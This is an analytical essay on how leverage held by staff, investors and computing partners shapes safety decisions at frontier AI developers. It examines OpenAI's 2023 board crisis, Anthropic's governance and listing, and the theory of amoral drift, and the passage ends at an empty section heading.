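# Whether employee and investor leverage pushes AI developers toward safety or toward speed

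## How staff, investors and computing partners gain power over an AI company

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. These frontier developers need researchers whom every rival also wants to hire, sums of money that few companies have ever raised, and data centres full of specialised chips. The people and firms that supply these things have leverage, meaning they can change a company's decision by withholding something it needs or, as many of them also own part of the company, by using their ownership rights.

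People who study the industry disagree about how that leverage affects safety. Some argue that staff and partners who stand to get rich from growth will push for growth. Others think executives cannot ignore their researchers, who can therefore restrain recklessness. A third group would rather trust investors than directors who answer to nobody. The suppliers of talent, money and chips may also mostly look after themselves, and help or harm safety by accident.

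### What a developer cannot do without

Skilled people are an AI company's scarcest input. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law, describes OpenAI's labour force as irreplaceable. It adds that AI developers, unlike most workers, have little reason to fear layoffs or low wages, because another employer would hire them quickly. A young company rarely has the cash to pay what such people can demand, and banks seldom lend to firms with uncertain prospects. So it pays them partly in equity, a share in its ownership or future profits.

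Capital is another source of leverage. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, but its founders came to believe they needed far more money to compete. The sums have since grown. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, raising gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought stock in a concurrent private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, compares these sums with roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of those commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

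Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share registration document. But that sum and the proceeds of the listing together come to less than a third of what Anthropic has promised to pay. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or investors.

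Computing power is the hardest input for a developer to buy elsewhere at short notice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that without access to Microsoft's servers, the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" (the interviewer's paraphrase). At the time, OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft had also supplied most of OpenAI's cash.

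An AI company's investors are often its computing partners too. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and has owned about $1 billion of its stock since November 20, 2026. By Zinner's count, five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Staff, investors and computing partners also depend on the AI company, which makes some of their threats less believable than others. A supplier that cuts off an AI company loses that customer's payments and lowers the value of any stake it holds in the company. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI broke in 2023, although Microsoft had no part in the decision. A researcher with several job offers loses much less by quitting, so a threat to quit is more believable.

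### Four levers

Suppliers of labour, money and computing power have four ways to press a company:

- Leaving. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to quit en masse and take jobs at Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman.
- Speaking up. During the same days two venture capital firms, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, negotiated behind the scenes for Altman's return, according to a report that Mathews (2023) cites in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*.
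- Using ownership rights, which include votes, vetoes and the terms on which one kind of security converts into another. Anthropic's seven founders can elect three of its directors with a single share.
- Withholding money or computing power. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, but only as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached agreed milestones.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of exit and voice. Members or customers of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit is quick and impersonal, and managers who see membership or sales fall have to work out why. Complaints give managers more information but are easier to ignore. Managers are more likely to heed a complaint when the person making it could plausibly leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care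 most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice can also be applied to investors and computing partners. A cloud provider that stops renting servers to an AI company is exiting, much as an engineer who resigns is. A shareholder's vote is a form of voice, but unlike a letter, it can bind the company. Who gets to vote depends partly on the terms for converting non-voting shares into voting ones. Anthropic's commercial partners, such as Amazon, hold shares without general voting rights, and those shares generally become voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

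The general public has neither exit nor voice. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what they give up in a deal, but that the public has no contract with the company and so nothing to bargain with. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI system made possible cannot resign from the developer or sell its stock. Leverage protects such people only if somebody with bargaining power chooses to use it on their behalf, or if their interests happen to coincide.

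### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose the chief executive. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is governed this way. It is a unit of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The head of the laboratory answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to the board. No outside body can veto a release in the name of a mission. Outside investors also have little leverage, because the founders can outvote them and Google pays for much of its AI work from its other businesses and designs its own chips. Of the laboratory's staff, investors and computing partners, the staff therefore have the most leverage, and their shares are a stake in all of Alphabet, including its advertising business.

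Until 2025 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiaries in which investors and employees held their equity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote a director out, and usually only the directors or a state attorney general could sue to enforce the board's duties. Investors also accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment. Venture firms had bought in through tender offers, organised sales in which investors buy shares from existing holders, often employees. Mathews reported that these firms had no board seats and that the investment documents apparently contained nothing like a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves. The board could therefore formally overrule everyone. Microsoft's influence over the company came from the servers and money it provided.

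In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove that company's directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "mission guardians" for directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above profit. Investors still cannot dismiss OpenAI's guardians. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI tried to curb the guardians' power in 2025, but that its origins as a nonprofit supervised by Delaware and California made this difficult.

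The public benefit form lets directors weigh the public interest alongside other interests, but gives the public no way to make them do so. In Delaware, where these companies are incorporated, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue over how directors balance those interests. Anthropic conceded this weakness when it explained why it wanted more than the public benefit form.

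The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The founders fill the other three seats because a company they jointly own holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 percent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters", and business partners hold non-voting shares. Amazon and Google, both suppliers to Anthropic, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company in non-voting shares, so neither can vote for its directors.

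Outside investors used to have more power over Anthropic. Under its 2024 charter, the preferred stockholders, mostly venture capitalists and similar backers, elected one director of their own. They have no such seat in the listed company, where the trust fills four seats and the general vote fills three. Public shareholders have only marginal influence, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

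All of this describes formal authority, which is only part of the power over a company. A body with the right to decide may find that the consequences of using it are too damaging, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. A supplier with no vote may also have power, through a contract that the board would be foolish to ignore.

### What counts as safety and what counts as speed

Here, a push toward safety means pressure on a company to delay a release, test a system more thoroughly, disclose more about its risks, or support rules that would bind the company itself. A push toward speed means pressure to release earlier, grow faster or work under fewer constraints. A resignation letter expressing worry about extinction counts as a push toward safety only if it calls for one of the safety actions listed above, but it counts even if the company doesn't act on it.

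Some uses of leverage can push toward both safety and speed. Safety-minded researchers who leave a developer in protest put pressure on it, but if they then found their own company, they also add a competitor to the race. Fried and Reiter note that several researchers who left OpenAI after 2023 did this. Investment can also have both effects. Anthropic has long argued that good safety research requires building frontier models, which commercial success pays for. On that view, an investor who finances growth also finances safety. The argument has some merit, since some dangers appear only in very capable systems, but it also suits a company that wants to grow, and it leaves open how much of any added investment goes to safety.

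Support for rules can also serve both safety and speed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. An investor who backed that position would support an industry-wide limit without pressing Anthropic to slow down before it took effect.

### Three tests for the cases

Because the labels are slippery, each episode in the chapters ahead has to face the same three questions.

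Leverage may not explain a company's decision, even when its executives say it does. The company may have been planning to act that way already, and executives may find it useful to credit their staff or blame their investors. Holding a contractual right also proves little about whether it influenced a decision. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used these contracts to apply pressure. Better evidence would be a reversal soon after a credible threat, or testimony from someone who was present when the decision was made.

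The change may not reduce risk to outsiders. A new chief executive or a better pay deal may settle a fight inside the company without altering what it builds, how it tests its systems or when it releases them. Even a real delay may achieve little if a rival fills the gap. Fried and Reiter expect that when only one or two firms restrain themselves, competitors will rush to take the profitable opportunities they pass up. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because a careful company can also set a standard or give regulators something to copy. Still, a delay at one company is weak evidence of lower risk unless we also know what the others did.

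People who press a company usually have several motives, and a single demand can protect both the public and the value of their shares. Nobody can read motives reliably, but observers can often see who gained, who gave something up, and whether the same people kept pressing when it began to cost them money.

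## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By late Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors gave way after nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and venture capital firms lobbied for Altman and consulted lawyers. No court ordered these changes, and no investor had the votes to force them.

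### A dismissal prepared in secret

The board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

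Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his October 2025 testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. He said the idea was not feasible until several departures left the board with a majority that was not "obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors then asked him for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

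The secrecy let the directors act before Altman could respond, but it also meant they had prepared nobody else. Sutskever did not expect employees "to feel strongly either way".

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board's leverage was its legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an announcement published on Friday (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay on as an employee.

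Brockman quit the same day. So did three researchers, according to a report cited by SiliconANGLE (2023). They were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that assessed potential dangers from AI. All four quit outright, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job.

Investors spent the weekend pushing for Altman's return. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) said their campaign might also change the board. But the investors had few rights to support their demands. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) explained that most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer that April, which gave them no control.

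Meanwhile, the directors looked for another way to keep OpenAI running. On Saturday or Sunday they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others opposed it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify. A merger might have given the board executives and researchers who had no obligation to Altman, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have let OpenAI withstand a mass walkout.

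In those first days OpenAI's executives also met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which they said would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, not to preserve itself. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think November 2023 was one of them. Employees who heard about the remark took it as a sign that a director was willing to let their company be destroyed.

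On Sunday night, while Altman was back at headquarters to negotiate, the directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. The company also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

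Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's staff threaten to leave together and continue the same work under the same leaders. Any good researcher there could already have found another job, but leaving alone meant losing the colleagues who made the old job worth having. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it could now apply pressure without withholding either. Nadella said that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. The venture firms, however, would be left with a claim on the profits of a company that had lost its staff if the employees moved.

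The staff letter appeared on Monday. Nearly 500 people had signed it according to morning reports, and 747 of 770 staff had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever was one of them. He had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal but had not resigned from the board.

Several venture firms looked into suing that day. Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* that lawyers doubted the firms would succeed. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thought the investors would have a "weak case" because the law gives directors wide latitude to make business decisions that turn out badly. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut pointed out that the nonprofit structure gave employees more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists had. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit.

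Rivals made things worse for the board. The head of the software company Salesforce asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their salaries. OpenAI's customers began contacting its competitors Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI stopped functioning. Even so, on Monday night the directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations.

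They settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither rejoined the board at that point. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. The new directors promised a review of the affair, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman and Taylor gave staff the terms eight days later in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor had also returned.

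### What the signers wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the full letter, most of which concerns the directors' conduct. The signers accused the directors of jeopardising the company's work in how they removed Altman and Brockman, of negotiating in bad faith, and of replacing Murati within two days against the company's interests. They said the directors had supplied no written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. They also repeated the remark about the company's destruction and concluded that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI.

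The employees who signed the letter wanted every director to resign, two new lead independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to be reinstated. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had previously sat on the board. Their threat was slightly hedged, so signing committed them to much less than resigning would have. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms.

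The letter did not show whether its signers wanted OpenAI to release models earlier or later. They mentioned safety once, to observe that the company's work on it "shapes global norms". They objected that nobody had shown them that Altman had misled the board, but they did not deny that he had.

### The share sale that the crisis interrupted

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their equity. In October, Fortune (2023) had reported talks on a tender offer that would value the company at $86 billion. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, was leading the purchase. The sale would raise no money for OpenAI, but it would let staff cash out some of their equity units without waiting for a stock market listing. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal was in its final stages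 and could have closed in December.

The $86 billion valuation is the price of one unit multiplied by the number of units in existence, not the amount buyers were about to pay. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more. If 770 employees had sold $1 billion of units in equal shares, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real shares were surely unequal, and some of the sellers may have been earlier investors, but the figure gives an idea of what an ordinary employee had at stake.

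Press reports of the valuations differ slightly. For the sale in April 2023, Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* gave $27 billion, CNBC (2023) about $28 billion and Mathews $29 billion. For the sale that the crisis interrupted, Clark's early report gave "at least $80 billion", and later reports settled on $86 billion. On any of these figures, the price had roughly tripled in six months.

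News reports again gave two valuations, $86 billion and $80 billion, when the deal closed in February 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the price planned in October. The *New York Times* reported "$80 billion or more", which Reuters shortened to $80 billion in its headline, *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024). The $86 billion figure is consistent with "$80 billion or more", and neither account suggests that buyers asked for a discount after the crisis. Mathews had expected the sale to collapse without Altman. After Altman returned, Thrive kept the price, and the staff got their money about two months late.

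### What came out afterwards

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

According to the summary of its review, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported. But WilmerHale also found that they had rushed the decision without making a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and had not foreseen that it would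 destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day the review came out.

WilmerHale also attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. This is the most important finding for anyone who remembers the crisis as a fight between caution and haste, but there are reasons to treat it with some care. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement, and the staff had asked for Taylor by name. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale distinguished concerns about trust from concerns about safety.

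In their own accounts, the directors mainly cited a loss of trust in Altman. In a joint statement quoted in *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024), Toner and McCauley wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Both testified by video at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause". McCauley described repeated crises and said senior managers had brought their own worries to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

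Murati similarly testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman conceded that there had been misunderstandings but denied intending any harm. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

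Four senior people agreed, which strengthens the case, but they were not four independent witnesses, because much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He admitted in his deposition that it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

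One of the unchecked allegations concerns safety. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by an internal body known as the DSB. Musk's lawyer argued at trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. When asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever did not know. Even if the allegation is wrong, it helps explain why a board might see honesty as a safety matter, because part-time directors learn about tests and releases mainly from the chief executive. But the directors' testimony is about truthfulness, and a board can want truthful reports about a release without wanting to delay it.

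Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The jury sided with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the verdict is weak evidence on that question.

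### Why almost everyone signed

People have attributed the 747 signatures to money, loyalty to Altman, fear that the company would collapse, and anger at a board that would not explain itself. These explanations overlap, but each would produce somewhat different evidence.

If money was the motive, employees with large holdings should have signed first, those with few units should have hesitated, and most should have accepted any settlement that saved the share sale. The timing fits that motive, since a payout was weeks away, and so does the way OpenAI paid people. *OpenAI governance by force*, a commentary by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimated that technical staff made at least $925,000 a year, only about a third of it in cash. This outside estimate may be far off, but nobody disputes that equity was a large part of the package.

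Financial self-interest explains the near-unanimity less well. OpenAI was growing fast, so the 97 percent of employees who signed the letter almost certainly included recent hires with little equity to sell. Threatening to leave was also an odd way to protect equity, since a walkout would have ruined its value. The threat made financial sense only for employees who expected the board to give in or thought their equity was already lost.

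Sutskever's behaviour can support either view. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, he was the only one who held equity and the only one who publicly changed sides. Reuters reported from the trial that his stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025 and about $7 billion the following May. But he had risked that stake by voting against Altman, and he testified that on the Saturday after the vote he was not worried about losing it. His lawyer would not let him say what he had thought it was worth. He was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so pressure from colleagues would explain his reversal just as well.

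Loyal followers would probably act early, make some sacrifice, and insist on having Altman himself. Brockman, Pachocki, Madry and Sidor did at least the first two on Friday. The letter's signers insisted on Altman when they could have asked for a better board and a new search for a chief executive. Altman and Brockman may have encouraged them. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup", although that is secondhand.

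Loyalty to Altman does not explain every signature on the letter. Sutskever signed it even though he had accused Altman in writing of persistent lying and had recommended his dismissal. The 747 signatures therefore do not show how many people trusted Altman, and it is unknown how many other signers had doubts about him.

Fear of collapse can lead nearly all employees to sign a letter, even those who care little about Altman. An employee with no view about him on Monday morning can safely stay if most colleagues do, but if most of them leave, that employee is left at an emptied company with departing customers and worthless units. Signing carries little risk, because Microsoft has promised everyone a job and signers say only that they "may" resign. Each new signature makes collapse more likely if the board holds out, which gives the next person a stronger reason to sign. Under these conditions,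 signatures should accumulate quickly, critics of Altman should sign too, and signers should talk more about rescuing the company than about rescuing him.

That is close to what happened. The number of signatures rose from about 500 to 747 in a day, although part of the rise may only reflect the time it took to circulate the letter. Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position, according to people familiar with the situation. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His sworn testimony is direct evidence of one signer's motive, but he was not a typical signer. He had helped cause the crisis and had strong reason to present himself as trying to end it.

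The remaining explanation, which the signers gave in their letter, is that they had asked for evidence and received none, but this fits poorly with who signed and what they demanded. If a lack of evidence had driven them, people who knew the evidence should have declined to sign, and the rest should have first asked for an explanation or an inquiry. Sutskever signed, although he had written the memo and knew the evidence better than anybody. The letter contains no request for an inquiry, and its signers wanted the directors out and Altman back immediately.

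The directors' silence probably had a less direct effect. Employees could see one definite danger, the end of their company, and had only a single vague sentence to weigh against it. Showing them the memo might have persuaded some to wait, but it would also have exposed Murati as its main source while she was running the company, which may be one reason the board withheld it.

Fear of collapse, strengthened by the example of colleagues, is the best supported of the four explanations for why a large protest became nearly unanimous. This fear cannot be fully separated from money, because a collapse would have wiped out everyone's units as well as their jobs. A record of the hour each employee signed, how long they had worked there and how much they owned would do more to settle the question than any further testimony about Altman's character.

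### What the threat changed

The evidence that leverage caused the reversal is unusually good. Investors lobbied the board all weekend, but it appointed Shear anyway. It gave in only after Microsoft's offer and the staff letter, within about two days of them. The directors had not been planning to bring Altman back, and on Monday night they were still ready to refuse the staff's demands and see whether employees would really quit. The venture firms may have contributed by threatening to sue, but their pressure alone had already failed once.

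WilmerHale confirmed that the board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and the lawyers who spoke to Tong and colleagues saw little that investors could do in court. But the board could not run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back. Scholars draw opposite lessons from this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames superstakeholders, meaning suppliers of something essential who also hold large equity stakes, while Fried and Reiter worry more about guardians whom investors cannot remove.

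It is much harder to establish whether the reversal made the public less safe. The signers did not ask for a delay, extra testing or disclosure, so their letter was not a push toward safety. They did ask for the removal of directors who were trying to hold a chief executive to account. That loosened a constraint on the company, and in that limited sense it was a push toward speed, even if none of the signers wanted a faster release.

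Some later events support the same conclusion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She left after learning at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Her evidence shows that safety work declined under the new board, but not that the old board would have protected it or that Altman's reinstatement caused the decline. The new directors also made some changes that could help a worried employee, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

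There is little evidence that AI would have been safer if the board had refused to reinstate Altman. The directors had not dismissed him to slow the company down. If they had kept him out, most of the researchers might have moved to Microsoft, where they could have built similar models with ample money and computers and without a nonprofit board overseeing them. The move would have delayed them, perhaps by months. A merger with Anthropic could have reduced the number of competitors by one, but only if OpenAI's staff, who had just refused to work for their own board, had agreed to work for a rival's leaders. The directors might also have found enough people to keep the company running under Shear, whose dedication to AI safety Altman later praised.

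The gains from Altman's return suggest that money may have been a motive. Employees sold their units at the full price. Venture firms kept investments that had looked worthless on Monday. Microsoft kept its partner and gained a non-voting board seat. Toner and McCauley, the two directors who lost most, had no financial stake in the company.

None of this proves that the winners acted for gain, because people who sincerely believed that Altman's return was best for the mission would have benefited in the same way. Their motives would have been easier to distinguish if they had needed to sacrifice something, but hardly anyone did. The researchers who resigned on Friday took a real risk, but they had their jobs back within days. The other signers never had to choose between their demand and their equity, since the board gave in first. "We didn't lose a single employee," Altman wrote when he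 returned, so nobody found out how many of the 747 signers would have left.

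## The case that equity turns staff and partners toward growth

Many of the people and firms that AI developers depend on gain when the developers' value rises. The argument that the leverage these people and firms have pushes developers toward speed starts from an older theory about ordinary shareholders, which explains how people who dislike harm can still hand a company to someone who will cause it.

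### Why shareholders with a conscience sell to a "dirty" bidder

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethics, and leave good causes to their owners. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) replied that this works only when the profit and the harm are separable. A shareholder can give dividends to charity as easily as the company could. But if a shop sells high-capacity magazines used in mass killings, its owners may do less good by spending the profits on gun control than by stopping the sales. If an AI company releases a model too early, its shareholders could find it just as hard to undo the harm with their profits.

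In one of Hart and Zingales's examples, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 while causing pollution that does $60 of harm to other people. Polluting gives the owners $50 more but leaves society as a whole $10 worse off. Hart and Zingales assume that each shareholder puts a weight from zero to one on harm to others, but only when that shareholder feels responsible for it. Shareholders vote as if their own ballot will decide the result, since otherwise it makes no difference. They compare the extra $50 with $60 multiplied by their weight, so anyone with a weight above five-sixths votes for the clean choice.

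Now suppose that most shareholders would vote that way, the board intends to stay clean, and all the shares together are worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy every share at a price that values the company at, say, $120. The bidder will pay this whether or not enough owners sell, and announces that after winning a majority it will force out the remaining owners at $110. Each shareholder can then reason as follows:

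- If the bid is going to fail, selling is still better, because the seller collects $120 and can buy the shares back at $100.
- If the bid is going to succeed, selling brings $120 and holding out brings $110.
- One small owner's decision almost never settles whether the bid succeeds, so the seller feels hardly any responsibility for the pollution.

Every shareholder sells, including those who would have voted against the bidder's plan. Directors who want to avoid such a bid have to adopt the harmful but more profitable practices themselves. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

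Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company. A rich buyer with a conscience would have to pay $150 for a company that is worth $100 once it is clean. Hart and Zingales assume that this buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from the harm prevented. That assumption seems too strong for some philanthropists, but even a generous buyer would prefer that somebody else take the $50 loss.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that the takeover story is partly out of date. Court decisions in Delaware have made it hard to force out holdouts at a much lower price, and a common defence known as a poison pill in effect makes a bidder win a shareholder vote first, which lets shareholders act on their consciences again. The drift that remains comes largely from directors who believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. According to ProMarket, the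 theory predicts drift among shareholders who judge an act by its consequences, but the answer may differ for those who follow Kant and ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do.

Evidence on whether stock market pressure makes companies less careful is mixed. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reported on University of Texas at Dallas research that linked earnings expectations to 10 to 15 percent more employee injuries. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies followed by more stock analysts, and more discussion of safety when their managers present results. A listed company faces both pressure to meet earnings expectations and scrutiny from analysts, so Anthropic's listing could have either effect.

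### How AI companies armed their suppliers

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the concept of amoral drift to AI companies, in December 2023. According to Board Agenda, he wrote that it might be possible to design a company that resists the drift, but that nobody had yet done so.

Hart and Zingales's mechanism fits those companies badly. OpenAI and Anthropic had no crowd of small shareholders at the time, and a hostile bidder could not have bought control of OpenAI from its nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore proposes a different mechanism. The founders feared investors, so they took power away from them, OpenAI through its nonprofit board and Anthropic through its trust. But they also needed scarce researchers and computing power, and they paid for both partly with a share of future profits. On this view, the founders guarded against the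 wrong threat, because the profit motive moved from people the board could ignore to people who could bring the company to a halt.

A superstakeholder both holds equity in a company and supplies a resource essential to it. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little if the company doubles in value but may lose a job if it fails, so the engineer prefers that the company avoid large risks, as does a supplier waiting to be paid. Equity gives both of them a reason to favor more risk. An investor who holds equity but supplies nothing essential may want the same risks but has less power to insist on them. The chapter illustrates this with the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023, though it acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside the company.

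Hart and Zingales noticed part of this in a footnote, where they remark that a founder who wanted a dirty company could give its managers pay that rises steeply with profit. Some AI founders ended up giving much of their staff something similar, even though they wanted their companies to be clean.

Their theory, however, predicts that some superstakeholders are more likely to drift than others. A small shareholder sells to the dirty bidder because one sale won't decide the outcome, and a junior engineer among thousands can go along with a risky launch for the same reason. But a refusal from a chief scientist or a company like Microsoft might stop the launch. If people act on their conscience when they feel responsible, those with the most individual leverage should be the most restrained, and drift should be most likely among staff who are powerful as a group but individually replaceable.

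Hart and Zingales favour shareholder votes because voting lets owners act on their conscience. Most of Anthropic's staff and its commercial partners have an owner's interest in the share price but rarely get to vote as owners. This protects the company from staff who would vote for growth, but it also prevents others from voting for caution.

Computing partners may push for growth even if they hold no equity. Anthropic has promised to pay far more for computing power than it can cover with the money it has, so its suppliers will be paid in full only if it keeps growing. This gives them a reason to favor growth, even though they resemble lenders, who usually prefer caution.

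### A launch that pays its owners and harms everyone else

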